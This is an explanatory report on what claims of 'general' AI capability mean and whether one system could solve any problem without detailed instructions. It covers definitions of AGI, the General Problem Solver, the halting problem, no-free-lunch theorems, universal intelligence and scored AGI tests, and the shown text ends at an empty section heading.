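# Can advanced AI solve any problem without detailed instructions? What "general" capability means and what the evidence shows

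## What the claim says and what counts as an instruction

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contested term for artificial intelligence with roughly human breadth and ability. People often explain it as an AI that can solve any problem without detailed instructions. Someone states what they want, and the machine works out how to do it. AI companies and commentators now describe existing systems in similar terms. Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or come close with its model GPT-6 Astra. According to Musser, the term's meaning has shifted so much that AI met some older definitions several years ago, while today's systems still lack faculties that other definitions treat as essential.

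An early and clear form of the claim dates from March 2023, when Microsoft researchers published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 is a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word and then responds to whatever text a user gives it (the prompt). According to the paper's central sentence, as quoted by the AI news site The Decoder, GPT-4 could solve "novel and difficult tasks" in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law, psychology and more, "without needing any special prompting". GPT-4 is now several generations old, but later versions of the claim mostly repeat this combination of breadth, difficulty and the absence of instructions.

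Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance* describes one test in which the researchers asked GPT-4 for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 proposed putting the book at the bottom, the eggs on it in even rows, the laptop on the eggs, and finally the bottle and the nail. The prompt specified the objects and the goal but not how to arrange them.

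The Microsoft team claimed less than its paper's title suggests. GPT-4 made things up and made mistakes in mathematics, and the researchers wrote that it was not close to being able to do everything a human can. Outsiders could not check the results because the team had used a version that OpenAI never released and that Microsoft described as more powerful than the public one. The Decoder also questioned the results because OpenAI kept the contents of GPT-4's training data secret, and a model does better on tests that its training data contains. A task that looks new to the person who sets it can therefore already be in the training data.

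### Any problem, and how well

The popular phrase makes three claims. "Any problem" is about breadth, the range of tasks a system can do. "Solve" is about level, meaning how well the system does those tasks, and about reliability. "Without detailed instructions" is about how much instruction a person has to give. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

A system's breadth and its level of skill can vary independently. Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework also separates the two. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces the framework's definitions, in which performance is the depth of a system's capabilities compared with people's on a given task, and generality is "the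 range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, has very high performance and very low generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that the framework rates it a "Virtuoso" narrow system, a grade that requires 99th-percentile skill. General systems of around 2024 reached only "Emerging", one grade below matching the median skilled adult across most tasks.

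Because the definition of generality contains a threshold, a system's breadth depends on where that threshold is set. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a system attempts 100 kinds of office work and does 90 of them passably, 40 as well as the median professional and 5 as well as the best. Its breadth is 90, 40 or 5, depending on the threshold. If B(p) is the share of tasks on which a system reaches level p or better, then B(p) can stay flat or fall as p rises, but cannot increase. "Solves any problem" amounts to B(p) = 1 over all problems, at an unstated level p.

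Breadth also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists a scale that runs from mastery of one specific task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to closely related tasks, to success across most human cognitive domains. Even that top level is well short of solving any problem. Breadth is also hard to measure. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind framework, existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people.

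"Solve" also needs a careful definition. A system that gets a task right on one attempt in three has in a sense solved it, which may excite a researcher but be of no use to an employer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's 2022 definition of AGI requires resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to those of human intelligence.

Much of the public disagreement over AGI comes from people weighing these dimensions differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas concedes in Musser's article that predicting the next word is a single narrow task, but says that doing it well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and that a system that has mastered language can take on an open-ended set of requests. People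 who lose language through brain damage may still play chess or do mathematics, but he thinks language models differ because their language and reasoning have no clean boundary. As an argument about breadth, this is fairly strong. Ben Goertzel, who championed the term AGI when it was unfashionable, objects to the level of performance. He finds that Astra does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to the amount of preparation, arguing that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet before anyone types a prompt.

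### Four families of definitions

"General" has several meanings, so no single definition settles what "any problem" covers. In the independent monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) sorts existing definitions into four families and finds a weakness in each.

Under definitions based on task breadth, a system is general if it can perform any intellectual task a human can, about as well as a competent human. This is the popular meaning, and OpenAI's charter uses a related definition based on outperforming people at most economically valuable work. These definitions are attractive because one can, in principle, list tasks and score them. Kriuk objects that the list never ends, that "comparable to a competent human" means different things for different tasks, and that a system with enough narrow skills could qualify without having the property the definition was meant to capture.

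Under task-transfer definitions, a system is instead general if it can learn any task a human can learn, given a reasonable amount of experience. But "learn" could mean picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, training further, or retraining from scratch. A system with broad enough training may also only appear to learn a task, because its earlier training included something similar.

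A third family lists capabilities, such as reasoning, planning, memory, perception and social cognition, and checks whether the system has them. The Microsoft team used something like this. According to BigDATAwire (2023), it treated intelligence as the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, grasp complex ideas and learn quickly from experience. Such a list is useful for diagnosis, but no one has shown that a set of separate abilities adds up to general intelligence, and someone can always propose another item.

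The definitions in the last family rest on a single underlying mechanism, such as a universal method of inference or a learner that improves itself. Kriuk calls these definitions theoretically attractive but empirically fragile, because the mechanisms tend to be impossible to compute or verify, or too abstract for any result to count against them.

Kriuk argues that the field should pursue adaptivity before AGI, and that thesis is helped if every existing definition falls short, but the objections don't depend on it. They also explain why the popular claim is hard to pin down. "Any problem" belongs to the task-breadth family, while "without detailed instructions" appeals to the intuition behind task transfer, that a capable system can handle what is new to it. A system that had practised every task in advance could solve any problem without showing whether it could handle a new one.

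### What an instruction can supply

This report distinguishes four things an instruction can supply, though this is not a standard scheme in the field. For example, the request "Organise a trip to Lisbon for my parents in May" supplies little more than the first.

| | What a full instruction might say | If the requester leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Four days in Lisbon for two people in May | The system has to work out what anyone wants |
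| Method | Compare direct flights first, then hotels, and hold both before paying | The system chooses its own steps |
| Context | A budget of €1,200; one parent can't manage stairs | The system looks it up, asks or guesses |
| Check | Total within budget, names matching the passports | The system decides for itself when it has finished |

People who say that an AI needs no detailed instructions usually mean that it doesn't need to be told the method. Leaving out the method is a fair test of problem solving, because solving a problem largely means finding the steps. Missing context is different, because even the best system available can't find out about a parent's bad knee without asking if the fact is nowhere it can look. The goal is missing less often, although in ARC-AGI-3, a test made of games without instructions, the player has to discover even that. Software can do some of the checking,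 such as confirming a budget or the spelling of a name, but only the parents can judge whether they enjoyed the hotel, and only afterwards.

The length of the prompt also hides work that people did earlier. A language model on its own produces text. To book anything it has to become part of an agent, a system that works over many turns, calls tools and adapts to intermediate results, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes it. The software that makes this possible is the harness: it passes the model its inputs, tools and memory, and carries out the actions the model chooses. (Usage varies. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) records confusion over "harness" and "scaffold" even among practitioners.)

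Suppose two agents receive the Lisbon request in identical words. The first has only a web browser. A travel company built the second. Its engineers wrote a hidden page of standing instructions, connected the agent to a flight database, stored the family's preferences and trained the model on thousands of earlier bookings. Both agents may return a good itinerary, but the second result is much weaker evidence of what the model can work out for itself.

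"Sparks" raises the same issue on a small scale. AIwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023) highlights the finding that GPT-4 could use search engines and other tools with "very minimal instruction and no demonstrations", and describes a test in which it had to arrange a dinner using a calendar and email. GPT-4's use of tools without demonstrations is a real result about method. But a model that only writes text cannot open a calendar, so it needed access to the tools before it could show any skill in choosing among them.

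Kriuk writes that, in general, the human "has been moved, not removed". He argues that someone who writes a prompt template or decides which documents a model will see is still configuring the system, much as an engineer does when setting the parameters of a training run. Decisions that nobody makes by hand are settled by a default or, where there is none, by an automatic search, which people also designed. This is a useful warning about where to look for human involvement. But Kriuk seems to go too far in concluding that today's large models are mostly narrow because people outside the system do the adapting whenever circumstances change. A freelance translator also changes what she does when a client sends a new brief, and nobody would call her narrow for it. It is better to ask how much of the adapting a brief leaves to whoever receives it.

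How much instruction a system gets is also different from how much autonomy it has. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out in its audit of rival definitions that the Levels of AGI framework grades autonomy separately from breadth and level, as a feature of how people and systems work together. An agent that runs alone all night on a forty-page specification has more autonomy than a chatbot that answers a vague one-line question while its user watches, even though the agent was given more instruction.

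### The General Problem Solver

The question of who prepares the problem is almost as old as AI. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built a program called the General Problem Solver, described in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). The program compared the current state of a problem with the goal, picked a difference between them, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If the conditions for that operation were not met, meeting them became a new, smaller goal.

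The method was general in that the same procedure could work on logic or on puzzles. The preparation was not. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, set out what the program needed before it could start. One of his examples of a suitable task is the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. For this puzzle the list comes to roughly the following:

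- a test for the solution (everyone is on the far bank);
- terms for describing any situation (how many of each group are on each bank, and where the boat is);
- the possible moves, with the conditions under which each is legal;
- the differences that matter, such as people still on the near bank, and tests to detect them;
- a table that links each difference to the moves that might reduce it.

People supplied the goal, the context and the check in full, and in the last item they also supplied much of the method. The program only had to work out the order of the crossings.

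Simon called a problem well structured to the extent that it meets conditions such as having a definite test for solutions that a machine can apply, a way to represent every state and move, and an accurate model of the outside world if the solution has to work there. All of this must also take a practicable amount of computation. Designing a house meets almost none of these conditions. At the outset there is no definite test for a good design, and a new idea can always add to the list of possible materials, which for Simon included wood, ice and camel hides. Drawings and models also predict the finished building imperfectly, and Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked. Even chess is well structured only while the player considers a single move, because the opponent's replies keep changing the problem over a whole game. Simon concluded that problems in the world are ill structured and become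 well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver.

Critics took this to mean that the real thinking happens during the preparation. Newell and Simon replied that, if so, a person given several tasks of the same type would find only the first one a problem, since the structure would already be in place for the rest. Their reply shows that searching within a prepared problem is real work, but not that the program could have prepared the problem itself. Simon granted that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterwards.

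He did not think this meant machines could not solve ill-structured problems. He argued that the boundary between the two kinds of problem is vague, and that there was no reason to suppose AI would need unknown kinds of process to cross it. Progress was slower than the program's name implied. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell spent much of the next three decades working on the inflexibilities that had kept the early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind.

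A present-day language model accepts the architect's brief in ordinary words, without a table of moves written for it. If Simon was right, the structuring still has to happen somewhere. It may happen in training on thousands of similar briefs, in a harness that breaks the job into steps, or in the model's own work on the task. People who say that a system needed no instructions mean only the last of these, but the finished drawing alone isn't enough to tell where the structuring happened.

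## Whether one system can solve every problem: the mathematical limits and the dispute over them

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly over whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to humans. Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly*).

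LeCun's main example was chess, which he said humans play badly because they lack the memory and speed to search the tree of possible moves. Hassabis answered that it was amazing people had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. They were partly addressing different questions, since LeCun was talking about how well people do at one task and Hassabis about the range of things people have taken up.

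Hassabis and LeCun disagreed about which problems the word "general" has to cover, but neither thought existing AI had reached human-level AGI. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos a month later that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it, and that LeCun did not think large language models would lead to it.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, defines the two terms. Universal intelligence is the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, meaning any that a computer could in principle simulate. General intelligence, as Hassabis seems to use the term, is the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. Both definitions exclude some problems, because not every problem is computable.

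### Problems that no program can solve

The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. No single procedure gets this right in every case. The short proof of this goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936.

Suppose a program H always determines correctly whether a given program will stop on a given input. A programmer can then write a second program, D, which takes a program's text as its input and uses H to check whether that program would stop when run on its own text. If H outputs "stops", D loops for ever. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs about it, so H is wrong about D. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so no such program can exist.

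Majumdar (2026) points out in *The Relativity of AGI* that an unrestricted set of tasks includes some that encode the halting problem, so no algorithm can guarantee success on all of them, even with unlimited training data. But this result only rules out a single method that works for every program. Many individual programs are easy to settle, and a system can prove what it can and report that it can't settle the rest. It can also find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps. Undecidability refutes the literal claim that AI can solve any problem, but it has little bearing on the tasks people want done.

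Hassabis avoids the halting problem by limiting his claim to what is computable. He wrote that the architecture of a general system can, "in the Turing Machine sense", learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory. If this only means being able to run any program, it is a low standard, because an old laptop with unlimited memory would meet it and someone would still have to find the right program.

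Learning anything computable is a much stronger requirement, and on a strict reading no system can meet it. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can build a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. The sequence is computable, because a program produces it, yet the predictor gets every digit wrong. A different predictor, designed around that sequence, gets every digit right. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) proves similar results for learners that look for patterns in streams of binary data, showing that every learner fails on some tasks at which others succeed. Extra time, memory and data don't help. Hassabis may have meant only that people could set up the same architecture to learn each computable task separately. That is more plausible, but people would then be doing some of the work when they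 set it up.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Both sides also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem. Goldfeder and colleagues use it to argue that true generality is not feasible, and Hassabis concedes that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns.

A small example illustrates most of the idea. Suppose the inputs are Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and a function assigns each day a 1 for rain or a 0 for dry. There are eight such functions. A forecaster knows the values for Monday and Tuesday and has to guess Wednesday's. The table shows the results of guessing "same as Tuesday". Its last column, used later, assumes invented weather in which each day has an 80% chance of matching the day before.

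| Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday | Guess for Wednesday | Right? | Chance of this pattern if weather persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes | 32% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | No | 8% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | No | 2% |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | Yes | 8% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes | 8% |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | No | 2% |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | No | 8% |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | Yes | 32% |

The rule is right on four of the eight functions, and the opposite rule is right on the other four. Every possible rule gets exactly four right, because each of the four possible pairs of observations fits two functions, one with rain on Wednesday and one without, and any guess is right for only one of them.

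The general theorem has the same form. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) states that no algorithm beats any other when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems of a given type. People often cite this as proof that no general-purpose algorithm can exist.

"Uniformly" matters because it means the theorem counts every function as equally likely, so the weather on Monday and Tuesday carries no information about Wednesday. With the weather in the last column, "same as Tuesday" is right 80% of the time and its opposite 20%. A rule can therefore do better than others when the world has a pattern and the rule fits it.

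The uniform assumption is also strange because almost all functions have no pattern. Listing a function's yes-or-no answers for n inputs takes n bits. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits, so fewer than one function in 1,000 has a description that saves more than ten bits over the list. An average over all functions is therefore mostly an average over noise, which nobody wants a machine to predict.

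The 2011 paper replaces the uniform average with one that favors simple functions, in the spirit of Occam's razor. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. With that weighting, some algorithms beat others. Some even do very well on all structured classification problems, but these are computable only in the limit, meaning a computer can keep improving its approximation but never finishes.

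*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) gives the more practical reply that the learning problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks' built-in preferences fit it well. This is an empirical claim, so no theorem can guarantee it. It still seems to be the right kind of answer, since nobody needs a system that also works on problems that have no structure.

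So the theorem leaves room for very broad systems, but it implies that success on a new task depends on assumptions that suit the task. Those assumptions usually come from the system's design and training data, so a system that needs no instructions about method still relies on a lot of earlier information.

### Universal intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that covers all computable environments while giving simple ones more weight. It is the most exact version of "any problem" on offer:

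Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward stays between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
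- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) sets each environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one millionth, so doing well in the first matters 1,024 times as much. Because the weights are unequal, the uniform version of the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply, and some agents score higher than others.

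No computer can work out the score exactly. Finding K(μ) would mean searching all the shorter programs for one that reproduces μ. Some of those programs never finish, and because of the halting problem, no general method can identify which ones. Goldfeder and colleagues note that Legg and Hutter themselves saw practical challenges to building a test on the measure.

Even an agent with the highest possible score could not solve every problem. Suppose an environment has two doors. One leads to a room where every later action earns a reward, the other leads to an empty room, and the agent cannot go back. A second environment is identical except that the doors are swapped. No agent, however intelligent, can be sure of doing well in both, because it lacks the context to tell them apart before choosing.

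The measure also assumes feedback that ordinary requests often lack. After each action, the environment sends the agent a reward, a number that shows how well things are going. In terms of the Lisbon example, the agent has to find its own method and learn the rules as it goes, but the environment supplies the check. Someone who wants a holiday for their parents doesn't give a score after every search. An agent with high universal intelligence would be extremely good at pursuing a score, but the measure doesn't show how well it would do without one.

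### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to drop AGI as a goal. They argue that a definition should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that each popular one fails at least one of these criteria. In their view, Legg and Hutter's definition isn't feasible, because no finite system could perform strongly across the vast range it covers. Definitions limited to human abilities are inconsistent, because a limited range isn't general. OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, is hard to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing.

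Their case against human generality starts with Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. Programs that are not especially hard to write play far better than he does, so he is good at chess only by human standards. They reply to Hassabis that even if the brain approximates a Turing machine, its finite memory, time and attention restrict it to computing a tiny fraction of possible functions.

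That is true, but almost all of the missing functions are patternless, so being unable to represent them is no great loss. LeCun made a better argument in February 2026. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports him saying that people think they are general because they can only imagine problems they understand. He named route planning and equation solving as things humans do terribly compared with computers. These tasks are structured and useful, so human weakness at them counts against treating human ability as the measure of everything.

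Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) as a replacement. An SAI system can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This is similar to how François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, but Goldfeder and colleagues reject both the label "general" and human performance as the benchmark.

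They expect specialized systems to outperform general ones. They argue that a system with finite energy has almost none for each task if it spreads that energy over infinitely many, and that training on several tasks at once can make a model worse at some of them. Their example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which made dramatic gains by concentrating on that one problem. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would do as well.

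The energy argument seems to reach its conclusion too quickly. It treats the energy needed for each task as separate, but learning to read helps with every job that comes with written instructions. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on many tasks can help when the tasks share structure, so whether breadth takes more effort or less depends on the tasks. AlphaFold shows that specialising can work very well, but one success can't establish how often it is the better choice.

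SAI also keeps much of what the paper objects to. It must still exceed humans at "any task humans can do", though it can learn a task first instead of performing it immediately. This makes the goal more feasible, since a system can learn tasks one at a time as needed. But measuring the speed of learning requires choosing which tasks to test and what level counts as having learned them, and the paper leaves open how to decide which tasks outside the human range are useful. The growing list of tasks also makes SAI hard to assess, as it did with OpenAI's definition.

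It also matters whether the system or its engineers do the adapting. Goldfeder and colleagues suggest combining specialist systems into larger ones and engineering the coordination between them. This could produce excellent results, but people would do more of the preparation.

### Generality over a stated range of tasks

If a system can't cover everything, anyone who calls it general has to say what it does cover. Majumdar includes this in the definition of generality, which is an agent's expected score on tasks from a given distribution, within a given budget. A task consists of an environment and a rule for scoring what happens in it. The distribution specifies how often each task comes up, and the budget limits computing power, memory, practice, time and use of tools.

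Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of letters and 40% of spreadsheets (the numbers are invented). In an office where 80% of the tasks are letters and the rest are spreadsheets, it succeeds 84% of the time. In an office with the proportions reversed, the same agent succeeds 51% of the time. How general the agent is can be defined only relative to a mix of tasks, so Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI without a stated distribution of tasks is undefined rather than false.

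Majumdar also offers a stricter version, the highest level the agent reaches on at least a fixed share of tasks, such as 95%. This suits the popular claim better than an average does, because "any problem" suggests few failures, and an average can hide a whole category of them.

Majumdar also derives that an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can make a system no longer qualify as AGI. How serious this is depends on what counts as small. If 1% of the tasks are replaced, an average score on a scale from 0 to 1 can fall by at most 0.01, so only a system that was barely passing would fail. The problem is more serious if every task changes slightly, for instance through rewording, and the system is sensitive to the change. The mathematics shows only that such sensitivity is possible, so testing is needed to find out whether a given system has it.

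Majumdar also concludes that no computable procedure, including an agent's assessment of itself, can correctly certify for every possible agent whether it is an AGI in this sense. As with the halting problem, no general method can determine from a program's text how it will behave. In practice, people have to test systems on samples of tasks and accept some uncertainty, as they do when hiring employees.

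Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) are more optimistic about measurement in *On the Measure of a Model*. They define generality in almost the same way, as a model's expected performance over an environment of tasks, and want evaluators to measure it instead of intelligence. They reject the assumptions, often made in intelligence testing, that a fixed set of tasks can represent all others and that a single underlying trait explains success. As evidence, they show that models' results on the ARC-AGI puzzles don't track their results on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. This is a good reason not to treat one benchmark as representative of all tasks, though two tests can disagree even if some common ability contributes to both.

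Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers building robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot for all three sports. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and builds a robot that fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" that would produce skill at each sport, but no such quantity captures the sports' conflicting demands. Dhar and colleagues take this to show that one can pursue generality without the other two assumptions. It does, but they stipulate that athletic intelligence fails, so the thought experiment is not evidence that no such trait exists.

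They then point out that two models can have the same average even if one fails on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. To address this, they plot success against difficulty and call a model more general the less its successes spread out along the difficulty scale. On its own, this measure would give a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 but no harder ones a score about 32 times as high as that of a model that solves every task up to difficulty 10. The measure therefore makes sense only for comparing models of similar ability, which is another reason to report breadth and level separately.

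Dhar and colleagues also extend a result from learning theory to show that using n tasks instead of one shrinks the bound on the gap between measured and true performance by a factor of about √n. A hundred tasks would make the bound about ten times tighter. But the guarantee covers only further tasks from the same environment, so an employer who sees a system's results on a hundred programming exercises may learn a lot about how it will do on the next one and very little about how it would run a shop.

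### What "any" can still mean

Hassabis's definition of AGI is much narrower than his remark about Turing machines. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes him at Davos describing a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including the creativity to propose a new theory of physics or start a new genre of art. He also included physical skill. Under this definition, "any problem" means any problem that people, at their best, can solve.

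None of the theorems above rules this out, but some critics still think it is impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that building AGI would require modelling systems of a kind that mathematics cannot adequately model. The essay answers two sets of objections. The first is theoretical and draws on theorems that a large enough neural network can approximate a very wide class of functions. However, the existence of a suitable network doesn't mean that training will find it. In its strongest form, the theoretical objection also draws on the principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, which would include a brain. This is a stronger objection than the theorems if its premise about physics is right. The second set is empirical and holds that rising benchmark scores show AI systems acquiring general capabilities step by step. Such scores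 are evidence about the tasks in the benchmarks, but can't by themselves show that the remaining human abilities are within reach. A simpler objection to the essay's argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without a mathematical model of it, so it isn't obvious that engineers need one.

The range of human abilities is therefore a coherent but vague target, because people differ greatly and no individual can do everything that some human has done. Anyone testing the claim still has to choose the tasks, the level of performance, the budget and the acceptable failure rate.

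"Any" can then mean "whichever one you pick", as when a restaurant guest can order any dish on the menu. For AI, this means that a person can choose a task from a stated range, one the developers did not prepare for individually, and expect the system to do it to a stated level most of the time. This is the reading consistent with the mathematical limits, and experiments can test it.

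## Definitions of AGI that can be scored

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult, and turns that definition into a score from 0% to 100%. It specifies the tasks, the pass mark and the comparison group, all of which a testable claim of generality needs. More than thirty people wrote the paper, including Gary Marcus, whose own definition of AGI stresses reliability, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

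The test follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, as do most modern intelligence tests for people. Psychologists built the theory using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. Each group suggests an underlying ability. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory and made each worth 10 points.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
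|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a stranger's hobby two days later | 0 | 0 |
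| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; keep a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name a colour as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The weights are equal mainly because it's unclear which abilities should count more. In people, on-the-spot reasoning predicts performance on many other mental tasks, which would be a reason to weight it more heavily, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't assume that the same link holds in AI systems.

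### How a system earns points

Each domain is divided into narrower abilities, usually worth one to four points each, and most of these have a pass mark. For science, a system can earn both available points by getting the top grade in Advanced Placement exams in any two of physics, chemistry and biology, so it could get full marks without knowing any biology. These exams are optional university-level tests that American students take in high school.

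The evaluators test induction with Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver finds the missing piece of a pattern. A system earns no points below the human median, one point between the median and the 90th percentile, and two points at the 90th percentile or above. The evaluators give the puzzles once in words and once as pictures, and GPT-5 earned two of the four possible points.

Pass marks make the total score coarse. A model gains a point by moving from the 49th to the 50th percentile on the matrices, but gains nothing by climbing from the 51st to the 89th. So GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean it was 57% of the way to AGI, in effort or in time. Hendrycks and colleagues also set the standard for 100% themselves. They write that it describes someone highly proficient in every tested area, which is much more than having a degree.

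The paper specifies tasks, gives examples and names some existing benchmarks, but it has no fixed set of questions and lets graders use the best tests available. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers. It also means that two careful graders could arrive at different totals.

GPT-5's 30-point gain came from seven domains. Ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, and neither earned any of the four points for avoiding invented facts. (One sample question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which he never fought.) GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 on speed, partly because it handled images and sound slowly.

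In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the totals show where models stood in 2025 and shouldn't be treated as current.

The zero for memory also depends on a rule that external tools must be switched off. The evaluators test long-term storage in a new session, after days' worth of other activity. In ordinary use, developers often get around poor memory by putting whole document collections into the model's prompt or connecting the model to a search system. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. A very long prompt is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and doesn't scale to weeks of accumulated experience.

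That seems right as a diagnosis of the model, but a customer uses the whole product. DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* favors testing the system with its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose the parts and it may be impossible to separate them. The paper accepts that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, which is awkward because we don't consider a person more intelligent for having a calculator. If a company added a searchable notebook to GPT-5, the model's memory score could stay at zero under the first rule and rise under DeepMind's.

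### Well-scoped tasks

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their test as "a large collection of well-scoped tasks". A well-scoped task comes with a goal, the relevant facts and a way to recognise a right answer, so the solver only has to supply the method. The total score is therefore mainly evidence about the range of problems an AI can solve, and the test barely examines whether it can solve them without detailed instructions.

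The sample planning problem gives a traveller 14 days for three cities, with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik. The traveller must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and direct flights connect London with each of the other two cities. Each travel day counts for both cities, and the only order that works is Reykjavik, London, Bucharest. Solving this takes real planning, but the problem is closer in structure to the missionaries and cannibals puzzle than to "Organise a trip to Lisbon for my parents in May", because someone has already decided where to go, for how long, and what counts as a valid plan.

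A few items do leave out some of the instructions. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player sorts cards by an unstated rule and learns only whether each choice was right. Once the player has found the rule, it changes without warning. A system passes if it makes fewer than 15 errors. This item is worth one point out of 100, and both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on it. Another point goes to systems that remember a user's preferences and apply them unprompted a week later, such as signing formal emails one way and emails to a partner another. Both models scored zero on that item too, and on everything else in long-term storage.

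The test also includes questions that the material can't answer. For example, after watching *Star Wars*, the system has to say how many midi-chlorians (microscopic life forms mentioned in later films) Darth Vader has according to Ben Kenobi. The correct answer is that the film doesn't discuss it. These questions test whether the system notices that a fact is missing, which is part of handling an incomplete request, but not how it then decides whether to ask, look the fact up or guess.

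### Whether strengths make up for gaps

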